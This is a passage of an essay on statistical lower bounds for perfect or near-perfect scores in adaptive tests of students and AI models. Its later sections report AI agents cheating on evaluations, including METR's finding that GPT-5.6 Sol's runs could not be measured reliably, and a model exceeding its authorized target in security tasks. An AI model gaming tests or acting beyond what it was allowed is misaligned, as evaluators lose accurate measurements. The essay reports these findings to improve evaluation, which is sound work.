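*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) looked for methods that avoid such reversals. It used a simulation and data from a working school test that uses the Rasch model and places several grades on one scale. An acceptable score for a perfect record had to be finite, higher than the maximum likelihood estimate for students with one wrong answer, and higher than the difficulty of the items the student saw. Assigned constants and the variants of maximum likelihood met these conditions. The posterior mode met them only when the prior's standard deviation was 4 or more.

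The five-item example illustrates why the prior has to be so wide. One wrong answer out of five gives a maximum likelihood estimate of 3.4, and a prior standard deviation of 2 puts the perfect record just above it, at 3.5. With 40 items of difficulty 2, one wrong answer gives 5.7. A perfect record gets a lower estimate, 5.4, if the standard deviation is 2, but 6.6 if it is 4. The three conditions are sensible for a school test, since a student should not get a lower score for answering one more item correctly. But they concern the order of the scores, so a method can meet all three and still give an estimate far from a student's true ability.

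Han proposed fences because existing remedies had drawbacks. Bayesian estimates pull scores towards the centre of the prior, which compresses the scale. Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk tested fences in a multistage test, which adapts by choosing blocks of items instead of single items. They used the characteristics of 159 eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2015, an international school study, and simulated 5,000 examinees with normally distributed abilities and 5,000 with abilities spread evenly between −3 and 3. Combining these two groups with four block lengths, two test designs and three estimation methods gave 48 conditions.

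Maximum likelihood was very inaccurate in the shortest tests. With two blocks of five items and evenly spread abilities, its root mean square error was 6.0. Giving every examinee a score of 0 would have produced an error of only 1.7, so some estimates must have been far outside the range of true abilities. The items had an average difficulty of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so few suited examinees with abilities near 3. The posterior mean had the smallest errors, down to 0.25 in the longest test, and the errors with fences were nearly as small.

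The study is less clear about strong examinees. Its abstract describes maximum likelihood as less biased than the posterior mean at extreme abilities, but its results section reports the largest bias there under maximum likelihood. The averages over all examinees are good evidence that fences prevent absurd scores, but weaker evidence about accuracy near the ceiling, where a fence at 3.5 must affect the estimate.

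Bock and Mislevy simulated 100 adaptive tests at each of a series of ability levels from −3 to 3. At a reliability of 0.9 or more, the bias of the posterior mean was at most about 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of the population, but it became appreciable beyond that range. The small bias does not carry over to a real pool in which a strong examinee has run out of difficult items. The simulated pool had no hardest item, so the computer could always supply an item of exactly the best difficulty, and even the strongest simulated examinees continued to fail items.

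### The rules of a school testing programme

Smarter Balanced provides mathematics and English tests for US schools, from grade 3 to high school. Its summative tests have an adaptive part and a performance task with fixed items. Smarter Balanced (2026) states in its scoring specifications that maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for a perfect score, and it gives members two options. They can assign the highest obtainable score, or they can subtract half a point from the score on the item with the lowest discrimination and estimate ability as usual. Choosing that item lowers the estimate as little as possible, because it has the least weight under the programme's model.

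The highest obtainable mathematics score is 2621 in grade 3 and 2862 in high school, corresponding to abilities of 1.33 and 4.38. These caps date from the 2014–15 school year, and members may keep them, choose others that no more than 2% of students exceed, or have none. A cap also applies to students who made a few mistakes but whose estimate is above it, so a reported 2621 in grade 3 may not mean that every answer was correct. Smarter Balanced requires the calculated ability to be kept alongside the capped score, so an analyst can still distinguish some of these students.

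The cap does little harm to the programme's main purpose. In grade 3 mathematics, the highest of the four achievement levels begins at 2501, 120 points below the cap, so a student at the cap is in that level whether the true score is 2621 or 2800. The specifications treat results for individual content areas in the same way. A score must normally be 1.5 standard errors above the standard to count as "above standard", but a score at the cap counts automatically, and a plus sign may appear on the student's report. The student learns that the result is above a known level, but not how far above.

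The standard error at the cap is less informative. The programme calculates it as if the cap were the student's ability and limits the error to 2.5 units of ability, or about 198 points in mathematics. The calculation cannot give an upper limit for a student who made no mistakes, so a reader would be wrong to take the cap plus or minus the standard error as a range that probably contains the true score.

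If a student stops during the adaptive part of a test, the scoring software fills the remaining places with imaginary items of average difficulty and counts them all as wrong. Maximum likelihood then gives a finite estimate even for a student who answered everything correctly before stopping. The imaginary failures work much like Han's upper fence, except that they also penalise the student for not finishing.

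Schools and states have good reasons to want a finite number. An average cannot include an infinite score, and leaving out the best students would make a school look weaker than it is. Growth measures also need finite scores. Smarter Balanced plans to report student growth percentiles for an interim test in Oregon from the 2026–27 school year, and calculating them requires each student's estimated ability and standard error. Employers who rank applicants need scores too. Bock and Mislevy consider posterior means fair for this purpose if all applicants are scored with the same prior and the same precision.

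These uses are legitimate, but the number assigned to a perfect record can affect their results. Suppose 18 students in a class of 20 average 2500 and the other two have perfect records. The class average is 2512 if the perfect records count as 2621 and 2530 if they count as 2800. The median does not change, and Smarter Balanced offers it as one option when schools report content-area scores for whole grades. The problem is harder to avoid when measuring growth. The mathematics cap rises from 2621 in grade 3 to 2659 in grade 4, so a student who reaches it in both years appears to gain 38 points regardless of actual progress.

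Rankings of examinees with perfect records can reflect the items they received more than their ability. Suppose content quotas give one applicant five items of difficulty 2 and another five items of difficulty 1, and both answer every item correctly. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior mode is 2.2 for the first applicant and 1.7 for the second. The second applicant could not have earned the higher score on the items given. An employer choosing between them should give both some harder items.

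### Adaptive tests of language models

Researchers have begun to use adaptive tests on language models, mainly to reduce computation. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, repeatedly gives a new model the most informative remaining item and estimates the model's ability with the posterior mode. It usually stops after a fixed number of items, but it can instead stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen level.

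The method was tested on six models at between 61 and 94 stages of each model's training. A model generally improves during training, so its scores on a useful test should rise steadily. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, the rank correlation between training progress and score for one model, OLMo2-7B, was 0.99 with 500 adaptively chosen items and 0.91 with ordinary accuracy on 500 random ones. Late in training, accuracy fluctuated around the same level while the adaptive test's estimate of ability kept rising. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, compared with 0.75 in a random selection.

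Hofmann and colleagues say this delays saturation, and their results support that for models within the pool's range. The method gets more information from hard items already in the benchmark. They mainly tested models with about seven billion parameters, and the largest had 65 billion, so the experiments provide little evidence about a model that solves nearly everything.

Items that none of the 102 reference models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, because no results distinguish them. A stronger new model quickly reaches these items, and the test cannot rank them by difficulty. As in the example pool after the seventh item, each further correct answer raises the estimate only because the model has answered more items of the same assigned difficulty. Some of these items may also have gone unsolved only because their answer keys are wrong.

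Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulties regularly with results from newer models. This helps once some of those models solve items that the old ones could not. If a new model solves the entire pool, however, updating does not help, because the likelihood again has no peak and only the prior makes the posterior mode finite.

*Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* describes a test of medical questions that uses the posterior mean instead. The test starts with a random item, then repeatedly selects the most informative item and updates the estimate, using a standard normal prior. It stops when the standard error falls to a chosen level or the test reaches a maximum number of items. The prior soon has little effect on the estimate for a model of ordinary ability, but it keeps the estimate low for much longer if the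 model is far above the group that defines the scale. On Rasch items of difficulty 2, a model would need 34 correct answers in a row before the posterior mode reached 4.

The stopping rule can hide this effect. If the standard error includes information from the prior, as Bock and Mislevy's posterior standard deviation does, it falls to about 0.54 after the first 16 items of the perfect run in the example pool. A rule that stops the test once the standard error is 0.55 or lower would then give a seemingly precise estimate of 3.1, even though the examinee had not missed any items.

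A standard normal prior is also harder to justify for AI systems than for students. This year's eighth-graders are probably similar to last year's, so last year's distribution is a fair guess for a new student. A new language model may be much stronger than all the models used to set the scale, and developers often run the test to find out whether it is.

Evaluators can check how much the prior affects the estimate by rescoring the same answers with a wider prior. In the example pool, a system that solves 35 of the 50 items has a posterior mode of about 1.1 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 1.2 when it is 2. For a system that solves all 50, the same change raises the estimate from 3.4 to 4.6. The check uses only the recorded answers and the item difficulties, so it requires no new test runs.

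## Calculating a lower bound from a perfect or near-perfect record

To calculate a lower bound without choosing a prior or a cap, a tester can find the weakest examinee who would still have at least a 5% chance of producing the record. The 5% threshold is a convention and gives a bound at 95% confidence.

### The success rate after a perfect record

If a system solves each task with probability *p*, and success on one task does not affect the others, it solves all *n* tasks with probability *pⁿ*. The lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 0.05:

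$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 successes in 40 tries, the bound is 92.8%. A system with a true success rate of 90% would produce this record only 1.5% of the time, so the record is good evidence against a rate that low. It is poor evidence against 95%, because a system at that rate would produce it 13% of the time.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 1 − 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 40 tasks it gives 92.5%, which is slightly too low, and for very small tests it is much too low (40% instead of 54.9% for five tasks).

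High bounds require many tasks. A perfect record supports a success rate of at least 90% after 29 tasks, 95% after 59 and 99% after 299. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) does the equivalent calculation for an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of a detector of AI-written text. The detector must process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to support a rate below 0.1%.

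The confidence level also affects the bound. For 40 of 40, the bound is 94.4% at 90% confidence and 89.1% at 99%. Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, whose lower end is 91.2% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A report should therefore state the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided.

The 95% confidence level means that if testers always calculate bounds this way, at most 5% of their bounds will be above the true rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that one particular system's true rate is above its bound. The guarantee fails if testers choose which results to report. A system with a true rate of 92.8% has a 5% chance of a perfect record on one set of 40 tasks, but a 23% chance of at least one perfect record on five such sets. Reporting only the perfect set therefore gives a much weaker result than the formula suggests.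 *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* adds that a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the outcomes needs a different, sequential method.

### Records with a few failures

The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to records with failures. The lower bound is the success rate at which a system would have a 5% chance of doing at least as well as the observed record. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes it as the smallest value that a statistical test at the 5% level would fail to reject.

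Suppose a system solves 42 of 43 problems, the number in the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Doing at least as well means solving all 43 or failing exactly one, and any of the 43 could be the failure:

$$p^{43} + 43\,p^{42}(1-p) = 0.05$$

The solution is 89.4%, compared with 93.3% for a perfect record. One failure lowers the score by 2.3 points but the bound by almost 4. The bound for *k* successes in *n* tries is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets out, so the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.05, 42, 2) gives the same answer. For a rough figure, a tester can use the rule of three with 4.7 in place of 3 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

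Clopper-Pearson bounds are somewhat cautious because the number of successes must be a whole number. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), which deals with testing robots on few trials, removes this extra caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The method is valid on average, but two testers with the same 40 successes could report different bounds. A draw of 0 would give 92.8%, and a draw of 0.5 would give 94.4%. This is awkward for a published result because readers cannot reproduce the bound from the answers.

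### Why the usual error bar disappears at 100%

Most error bars on benchmark scores come from the normal approximation. With an observed success rate *p̂* on *n* tasks, the standard error is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 100%, 1 − *p̂* is zero, so the standard error is zero however many tasks the test had. This happens because the formula estimates how much the score could vary from the variation in the observed answers, and a perfect record has none. For a score of 42 out of 43, the formula gives an interval from 93.2% to 102.2%, which extends above the maximum possible score and has a lower end that is too high.

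*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports these faults in results from real language models on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. Error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation for large samples, shrank to nothing for some models and extended past the possible range of scores for others. The exact lower bound for a score of 15 out of 15 is only 81.9%.

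Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide.

Their advice suits two-sided error bars across the whole range of scores, but Clopper-Pearson seems better for an "at least" claim near 100%. For 40 of 40, the one-sided Wilson bound is 93.7%. A system with a true rate of 93.6% would get a perfect record 7.1% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too high more often than the intended 5%. The Bayesian bound is 93.0%, so the choice between it and Clopper-Pearson hardly matters here.

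### When the items are the whole population

These sampling bounds are unnecessary if the test covers every case the user cares about. Suppose a hospital uses 43 standard forms and tests a system on all of them. If the system always gives the same output for the same form, a score of 43 out of 43 means a success rate of exactly 100%, because there are no other forms.

A limited pool also raises the lower bound when the hospital tests only part of it. For example, the hospital might pick 40 of its 100 forms at random and find that the system handles all 40. If the system could not handle six of the 100, a sample of 40 would miss all six only 4.2% of the time, but with five such forms this would happen 7.3% of the time. The lower bound is therefore 95 forms out of 100, higher than the 92.8% for an unlimited set.

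This adjustment can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much benchmark scores would vary between samples of tasks. Leaving out the adjustment for limited pools caused errors of 13–35%.

When a system's output varies from run to run, repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks are still a sample. Anthropic's 350 successes in 350 runs on 35 Cybench challenges support an average success rate of at least 99.1% on those challenges, provided that the runs of each challenge were independent. For a wider set of security tasks, the same record would support a lower bound of only 91.8%, the bound for 35 successes on 35 tasks, even if the challenges were a random sample of that set.

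### Repeated tries and related tasks

A record of 40 successes could come from 40 tasks or from five tries at each of eight tasks. In the second case, the lower bound for the wider set of tasks can be between 68.8% and 92.8%, depending on how much the system's chance of success varies between tasks.

Let μ be the average success rate over all the tasks in the wider set. At one extreme, every task is equally hard for the system, so it succeeds on all five tries at a task with probability μ⁵ and on all 40 tries with probability μ⁴⁰. At the other extreme, the system always solves a fraction μ of the tasks and never solves the rest. The last four tries at each task then add no information, and the probability of a perfect record is μ⁸. Every other case lies between these two. Setting μ⁴⁰ to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 92.8%, and setting μ⁸ to 0.05 gives 68.8%. A tester who does not know how the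 chance of success varies across tasks can safely claim only 68.8%.

Different tasks can also depend on one another, for instance if they come from the same template or software project. Qiu tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Scores on samples of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

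Survey statisticians express this loss as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of items from each source and ρ (rho) measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical outcomes. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent items. For a test with eight sources of five items each, if ρ is 0.74, as Qiu estimated for GSM-Symbolic templates, the 40 items are equivalent to about ten independent items and the bound is 74%. If ρ is 0.037, the value for software projects in SWE-bench Verified, they are equivalent to about 35 and the bound is 92%. These figures are rough because the design effect describes the spread of scores, not the chance of a perfect score.

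Testers cannot estimate ρ from a perfect record, because its outcomes do not vary, so they have to estimate it from other systems. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much the spread grows when 40 tasks come from fewer projects. With two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% for a typical new submission. However, the study excluded submissions that solved more than 90% of the tasks, so it is weak evidence about systems near the ceiling. Without a good estimate of ρ, counting each source once is the safe choice.

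### Resampling by task family

Evaluators often handle dependence by resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer builds thousands of simulated records by drawing at random from the real one, with repetition allowed, and the spread of their scores gives the error bar. To account for dependence, it draws whole groups of related tasks. METR's suite in March 2026 had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and each model typically tried each task eight times, so the computer draws families first, then tasks within those families, then tries at those tasks.

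This method works when the record contains enough successes and failures in enough families. If every result is a success, every imaginary record is also perfect, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Drawing whole families gives the same interval, because no family contains a failure.

Resampling by family is still unreliable when the record contains one failure. Suppose a test has eight families of five tasks, with one failure among the 40 tasks. The family with the failure is missing from 34% of the resampled records. Resampling by family gives a lower bound of 92.5%, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives 88.7% even if all 40 tasks are independent. The resampling bound is too high because the method can only draw families already in the record, and cannot allow for weaker ones that the test happened to miss.

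Intervals based on few sources are unreliable even at ordinary scores. When Qiu resampled whole sources, intervals labelled 95% contained the true score 85% of the time with ten GSM-Symbolic templates and 53% of the time with two SWE-bench projects. With one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because every draw returned the same project.

### A lower bound on ability

On the ability scale, a perfect record has no finite maximum likelihood estimate and so no usable standard error, but the exact approach still works. The tester multiplies the probabilities of a correct answer on all the items and finds the ability at which the product is 0.05:

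$$P_1(\theta_L) \times P_2(\theta_L) \times \cdots \times P_n(\theta_L) = 0.05$$

For five Rasch items of difficulty 2, a perfect record has a probability of 0.05 when the chance of answering each item correctly is 0.05^(1/5), or 0.549. An examinee has that chance at an ability of 2 + ln(0.549/0.451), so the lower bound is 2.20. Point estimates for the same record ranged from 2.2 to 4.8 depending on the method, but calculating the bound requires only the answers, the item model and a confidence level.

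Twenty correct answers at the same difficulty raise the bound to 3.82. For *n* items of difficulty *b*, with *n* at least 20, the bound is close to *b* + ln(*n*/3), which is the rule of three on the ability scale. Doubling the number of items therefore raises the bound by only about 0.7.

When items differ in difficulty, finding the bound requires a numerical search, which a spreadsheet can do. For a perfect record on the 50-item pool from the earlier sections, the bound is 3.59. The point estimate for that record, the posterior mode, was 3.37, which is below the lower bound. The two are consistent because the prior gave such high abilities very low probability, and the bound does not use a prior.

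If an examinee misses a few items, the lower bound is the ability at which they would have a 5% chance of getting at least as many items right. For 19 correct answers out of 20 at difficulty 2, the lower bound is 3.29. In *Exact and Best Confidence Intervals for the Ability Parameter*, Klauer (1991) developed exact intervals for the Rasch model and also called them Clopper-Pearson intervals. Doebler, Doebler and Holling (2013) warn in *Optimal and Most Exact Confidence Intervals for Person Parameters* that on short and medium-length tests, the usual intervals often contain the true ability less frequently than they should. In *The UMP Exact Test and the Confidence Interval for Person Parameters*, Liu, Han and Johnson (2017) extended exact methods to a broader family of item response models and found a faster way to compute the intervals.

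Related items weaken this bound too. If the 20 items come from five families of four, the tester can choose one item from each family before seeing the results and calculate the bound from those five, which lowers it from 3.82 to 2.20. This method is cautious but valid whenever the families are independent, because no examinee is more likely to solve a whole family than to solve one item in it.

#### Lucky guesses

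On a multiple-choice test, even an examinee who knows nothing gets some answers right. The three-parameter model, of which *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) describes the Rasch model as a special case, includes a minimum chance of success *c*. With all items equally sharp at separating examinees, the formula is:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}$$

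With four answer options, *c* is about 0.25. Lucky guesses then account for part of the 0.549 probability that five correct answers require, so the bound falls from 2.20 to 1.59. The table gives bounds for perfect records on items of difficulty 2.

| Correct answers | No guessing | 25% chance of guessing | 50% chance of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.59 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 2.64 | 1.93 |
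| 20 | 3.82 | 3.48 | 2.95 |
| 40 | 4.55 | 4.24 | 3.78 |

Guessing matters most on short tests. Two correct answers to four-option questions give no bound, because guessing alone produces them 6.3% of the time. On long tests, the loss from guessing settles at about 0.3 units for four-option questions and 0.7 for true-or-false questions. Guessing matters much less when a system must write a working program, because a random answer almost never passes.

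### Perfect records on adaptive tests

Although an adaptive test gives different examinees different items, the probability of a perfect record can be calculated as it is for a fixed test, provided that the rules for selecting items and ending the test are fixed in advance. The computer then always chooses the same item after the same answers, so only one sequence of items can lead to a perfect record, and the tester can list it before anyone takes the test. An examinee completes that sequence by answering each item correctly, so the probability is the same product as on a fixed test with those items.

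In the adaptive example from the previous section, the first 16 items were two of difficulty 0, four of difficulty 1 and ten of difficulty 2. If the test stops after these items, a perfect record gives a lower bound of 3.25, compared with 3.59 after all 50 items.

Some tests, such as the medical test in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, start with a randomly chosen item. Each first item then leads to its own perfect sequence, and the tester calculates the bound from the items the system received. The bound remains valid because the random choice does not depend on ability, but it would not if the tester restarted the test until a favourable first item came up.

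Records with failures are harder to handle because two examinees with one failure each may have seen different items, and the tester must decide whose record is stronger. Clinical trials that change course in response to early results raise the same difficulty, and *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024) explains that exact intervals for them depend on a chosen ordering of the possible outcomes. The tester doesn't have to make this choice for a perfect record, because it comes first in any sensible ordering.

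### Uncertain item difficulties

All the bounds on ability assume that the item difficulties are known. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, which deals with a questionnaire for assessing disability, notes that scoring usually treats the estimated item parameters as fixed and ignores their uncertainty. If all five items in the example are half a unit easier than their recorded difficulty of 2, the bound also falls by half a unit, from 2.20 to 1.70, because an error shared by every item does not cancel out. Errors that differ from item to item partly do.

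The hardest items are a particular concern because they contribute most to the bound. METR, which measures difficulty in human working time, estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and the corresponding factor is four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to top the list if its length was overestimated, and this would make a lower bound too high. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with each difficulty at the low end of its plausible range and report both results.

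## Checking whether a top score is a lower bound at all

The calculations so far treat every correct answer as evidence of the ability the tester wanted to measure. If some correct answers came about another way, the formulas still give a number, but it may be higher than the true ability, in which case it isn't a lower bound.

The argument for calling every saturated result a lower bound is mostly right. An examinee that has solved a task can evidently solve it, and failing harder tasks doesn't change that. The Rasch model supports this. Forty correct answers at difficulty 0 give a lower bound of 2.55 on ability. If the tester adds ten items of difficulty 8 and the examinee fails them all, the bound from the total number of correct answers falls only to 2.51. If the examinee solves even one of them, the bound rises. Harder items could therefore have raised the bound, but hardly lowered it.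 *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI evaluation, claims more generally that testing behaviour "bounds capability from below" and gives no upper bound unless the examinee cooperates.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes close to this ideal case. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI had not planted a route for attackers, so no intended solution could have leaked. The institute said its results showed the models' minimum capabilities. If the attempts were independent, they support a success rate of at least 78% on this network. For similar networks in general, the 12 attempts count as a single item, and the same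 formula gives a lower bound of only 5%.

Other top scores are less reliable as lower bounds. The examinee may have cheated or seen the items before, the grader may have accepted wrong answers, or the tester may have reported only the best of many runs. The items may also measure a narrower ability than the one claimed.

### Answers obtained by cheating

AI agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work. In its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured similar behaviour in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch. Because rates vary this much between models,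 a low rate for one is no reason to skip the check for another. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect the rate.

A success is suspect if it took far less work than the task should need, or if the task has no legitimate solution. Testers can include such unsolvable tasks on purpose. OpenAI built a similar evaluation that gives a model difficult or impossible security tasks and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

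The main check is to read the records of the runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six runs per task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. If this process misses one run among 40 successes that involved cheating and should count as a failure, the lower bound on the success rate should be 88.7% instead of 92.8%. If it misses two, the bound should be 85.1%.

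#### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model would complete half the time. METR used a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

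| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It would have been wrong to report the last row as a time horizon of "at least 270 hours", because the passes that raised the figure so much were not evidence that the model could do those tasks. Someone who saw only that row might have made this mistake, reasoning that the model had passed nearly everything and that longer tasks could only have revealed more capability. The figure was also a point estimate, not the lower end of an interval, and it was far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable.

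Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. Discarding runs can also bias the result. Suppose a system solves 30 of 40 tasks honestly and cheats on the ten hardest because it cannot solve them. Discarding the ten leaves a record of 30 out of 30 and a lower bound of 90.5%, although the system can do only 75% of the tasks. Counting the ten as successes gives a lower bound of 92.8%, and counting them as failures gives 61%.

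Only the last of these bounds is safe, because a model that cheated on a run might have succeeded honestly, but couldn't have done worse than fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent claim would be "at least 5 hours", the lower end of the first interval. Even this would hold only if the reviewers had caught nearly all the cheating, and METR did not make the claim.

METR still judged the model from other evidence. OpenAI had shared other benchmark scores, which, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

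### Items the examinee has seen before

A model that has seen an item in training may remember its answer. The clearest sign of this is that the model can recite details that aren't in the task, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A large drop in the score on new items of the same kind is another sign, but harder to interpret.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had been exposed to older vulnerabilities, so it built a second set from 20 serious ones found between June and August 2026 in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on the second set.

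The 61-point drop is not a measure of memorization, because the new set may be harder for every model. OpenAI notes that some of the new vulnerabilities may not allow the required attack, so the best attainable score may be below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Part of that drop came from a limit on the number of steps, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. To separate difficulty from exposure, a tester would need old and new items of matched difficulty, or a comparison with a model trained before the old items became public. Until someone does this, the 100% is weak evidence of how Astra would perform on vulnerabilities it has never seen, and the 39.0% is the better starting point for a bound.

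If the tester knows which items leaked, removing them solves the problem. If 30 of the 40 items are clean and the system passes them all, the lower bound is 90.5%. The cheating example gave the same figure, but here it is valid because whether an item leaked does not depend on the system's success, whereas a system may be more likely to cheat on tasks it cannot do. The tester must therefore decide which items to remove without looking at the results.

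### Graders that accept wrong answers

If a grader rejects correct answers, a lower bound based on the score is still valid, though less useful. If it accepts wrong answers, as some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro did, the bound can be too high.

Suppose the grader passes a fraction *f* of wrong answers, and *q* is the lower bound on the rate of passes. The lower bound on the true success rate is then:

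$$p_L = \frac{q-f}{1-f}$$

For 40 passes out of 40, *q* is 92.8%. The corrected bound is 89.7% if the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, and 85.6% if it accepts half of them. A lenient grader lowers the bound fairly little when the record is perfect, because a weak system would still have failed sometimes. The formula assumes that the grader's errors are spread evenly over the items. If the grader accepts almost any answer on certain items, removing those items is better.

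Testers can estimate *f* by submitting answers they know are wrong, such as empty files, incomplete fixes and the failed attempts of weaker systems. They can also ask experts to grade a random sample of the passes. METR reports that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The passes on those tests may have been correct by the tests' own standard, but they are poor evidence that the agents produce work ready to use.

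### The best of many runs

Developers often run a model at several settings and publish the best result. In its results table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much the model reasons before it acts. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but the highest of several scores is probably partly due to luck.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of settings. If a system solved all 40 tasks at the best of six settings, the tester uses 0.05/6, or 0.83%, instead of 5%. The lower bound falls from 92.8% to 88.7% and is valid for whichever setting the tester chose. The same correction works for several versions of a model. It requires the full number of runs, including abandoned ones, so a report that gives only a maximum does not support a bound. A tester can avoid the problem by naming the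 setting in advance or rerunning the winning set-up on new items.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out a program's logic without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports a success rate for Astra of 88.0% with one attempt per task and 99.2% with up to four. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker or engineer who can retry and recognise a success, and the lower one to someone who gets only one attempt. If every task had the same 88% chance of success, four independent attempts would solve 99.98% of them, so the remaining failures were probably concentrated in a few harder tasks.

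### Items that measure different abilities

AI systems are often better at some items than at others of the same difficulty, but an item response model with one ability assumes they are equally good at both. A note by one of the main developers of METR's time horizon method puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. A perfect record on software tasks therefore does not give a lower bound for work that depends on vision, even if humans need the same time for both.

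On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, six independent runs would all succeed on only about 1.6% of tasks and all fail on another 1.6%. So human working time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for AI systems, or the tasks draw on different skills, or both. To investigate, testers can score each kind of task separately and check whether different systems tend to fail the same tasks.

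METR added more tasks that depend on judgement in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

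In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. This is a good objection to treating a high time horizon as a lower bound for all research work. It does not invalidate a lower bound for self-contained, automatically graded software tasks, if the report limits the claim to those.

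### Ability hidden by weak elicitation

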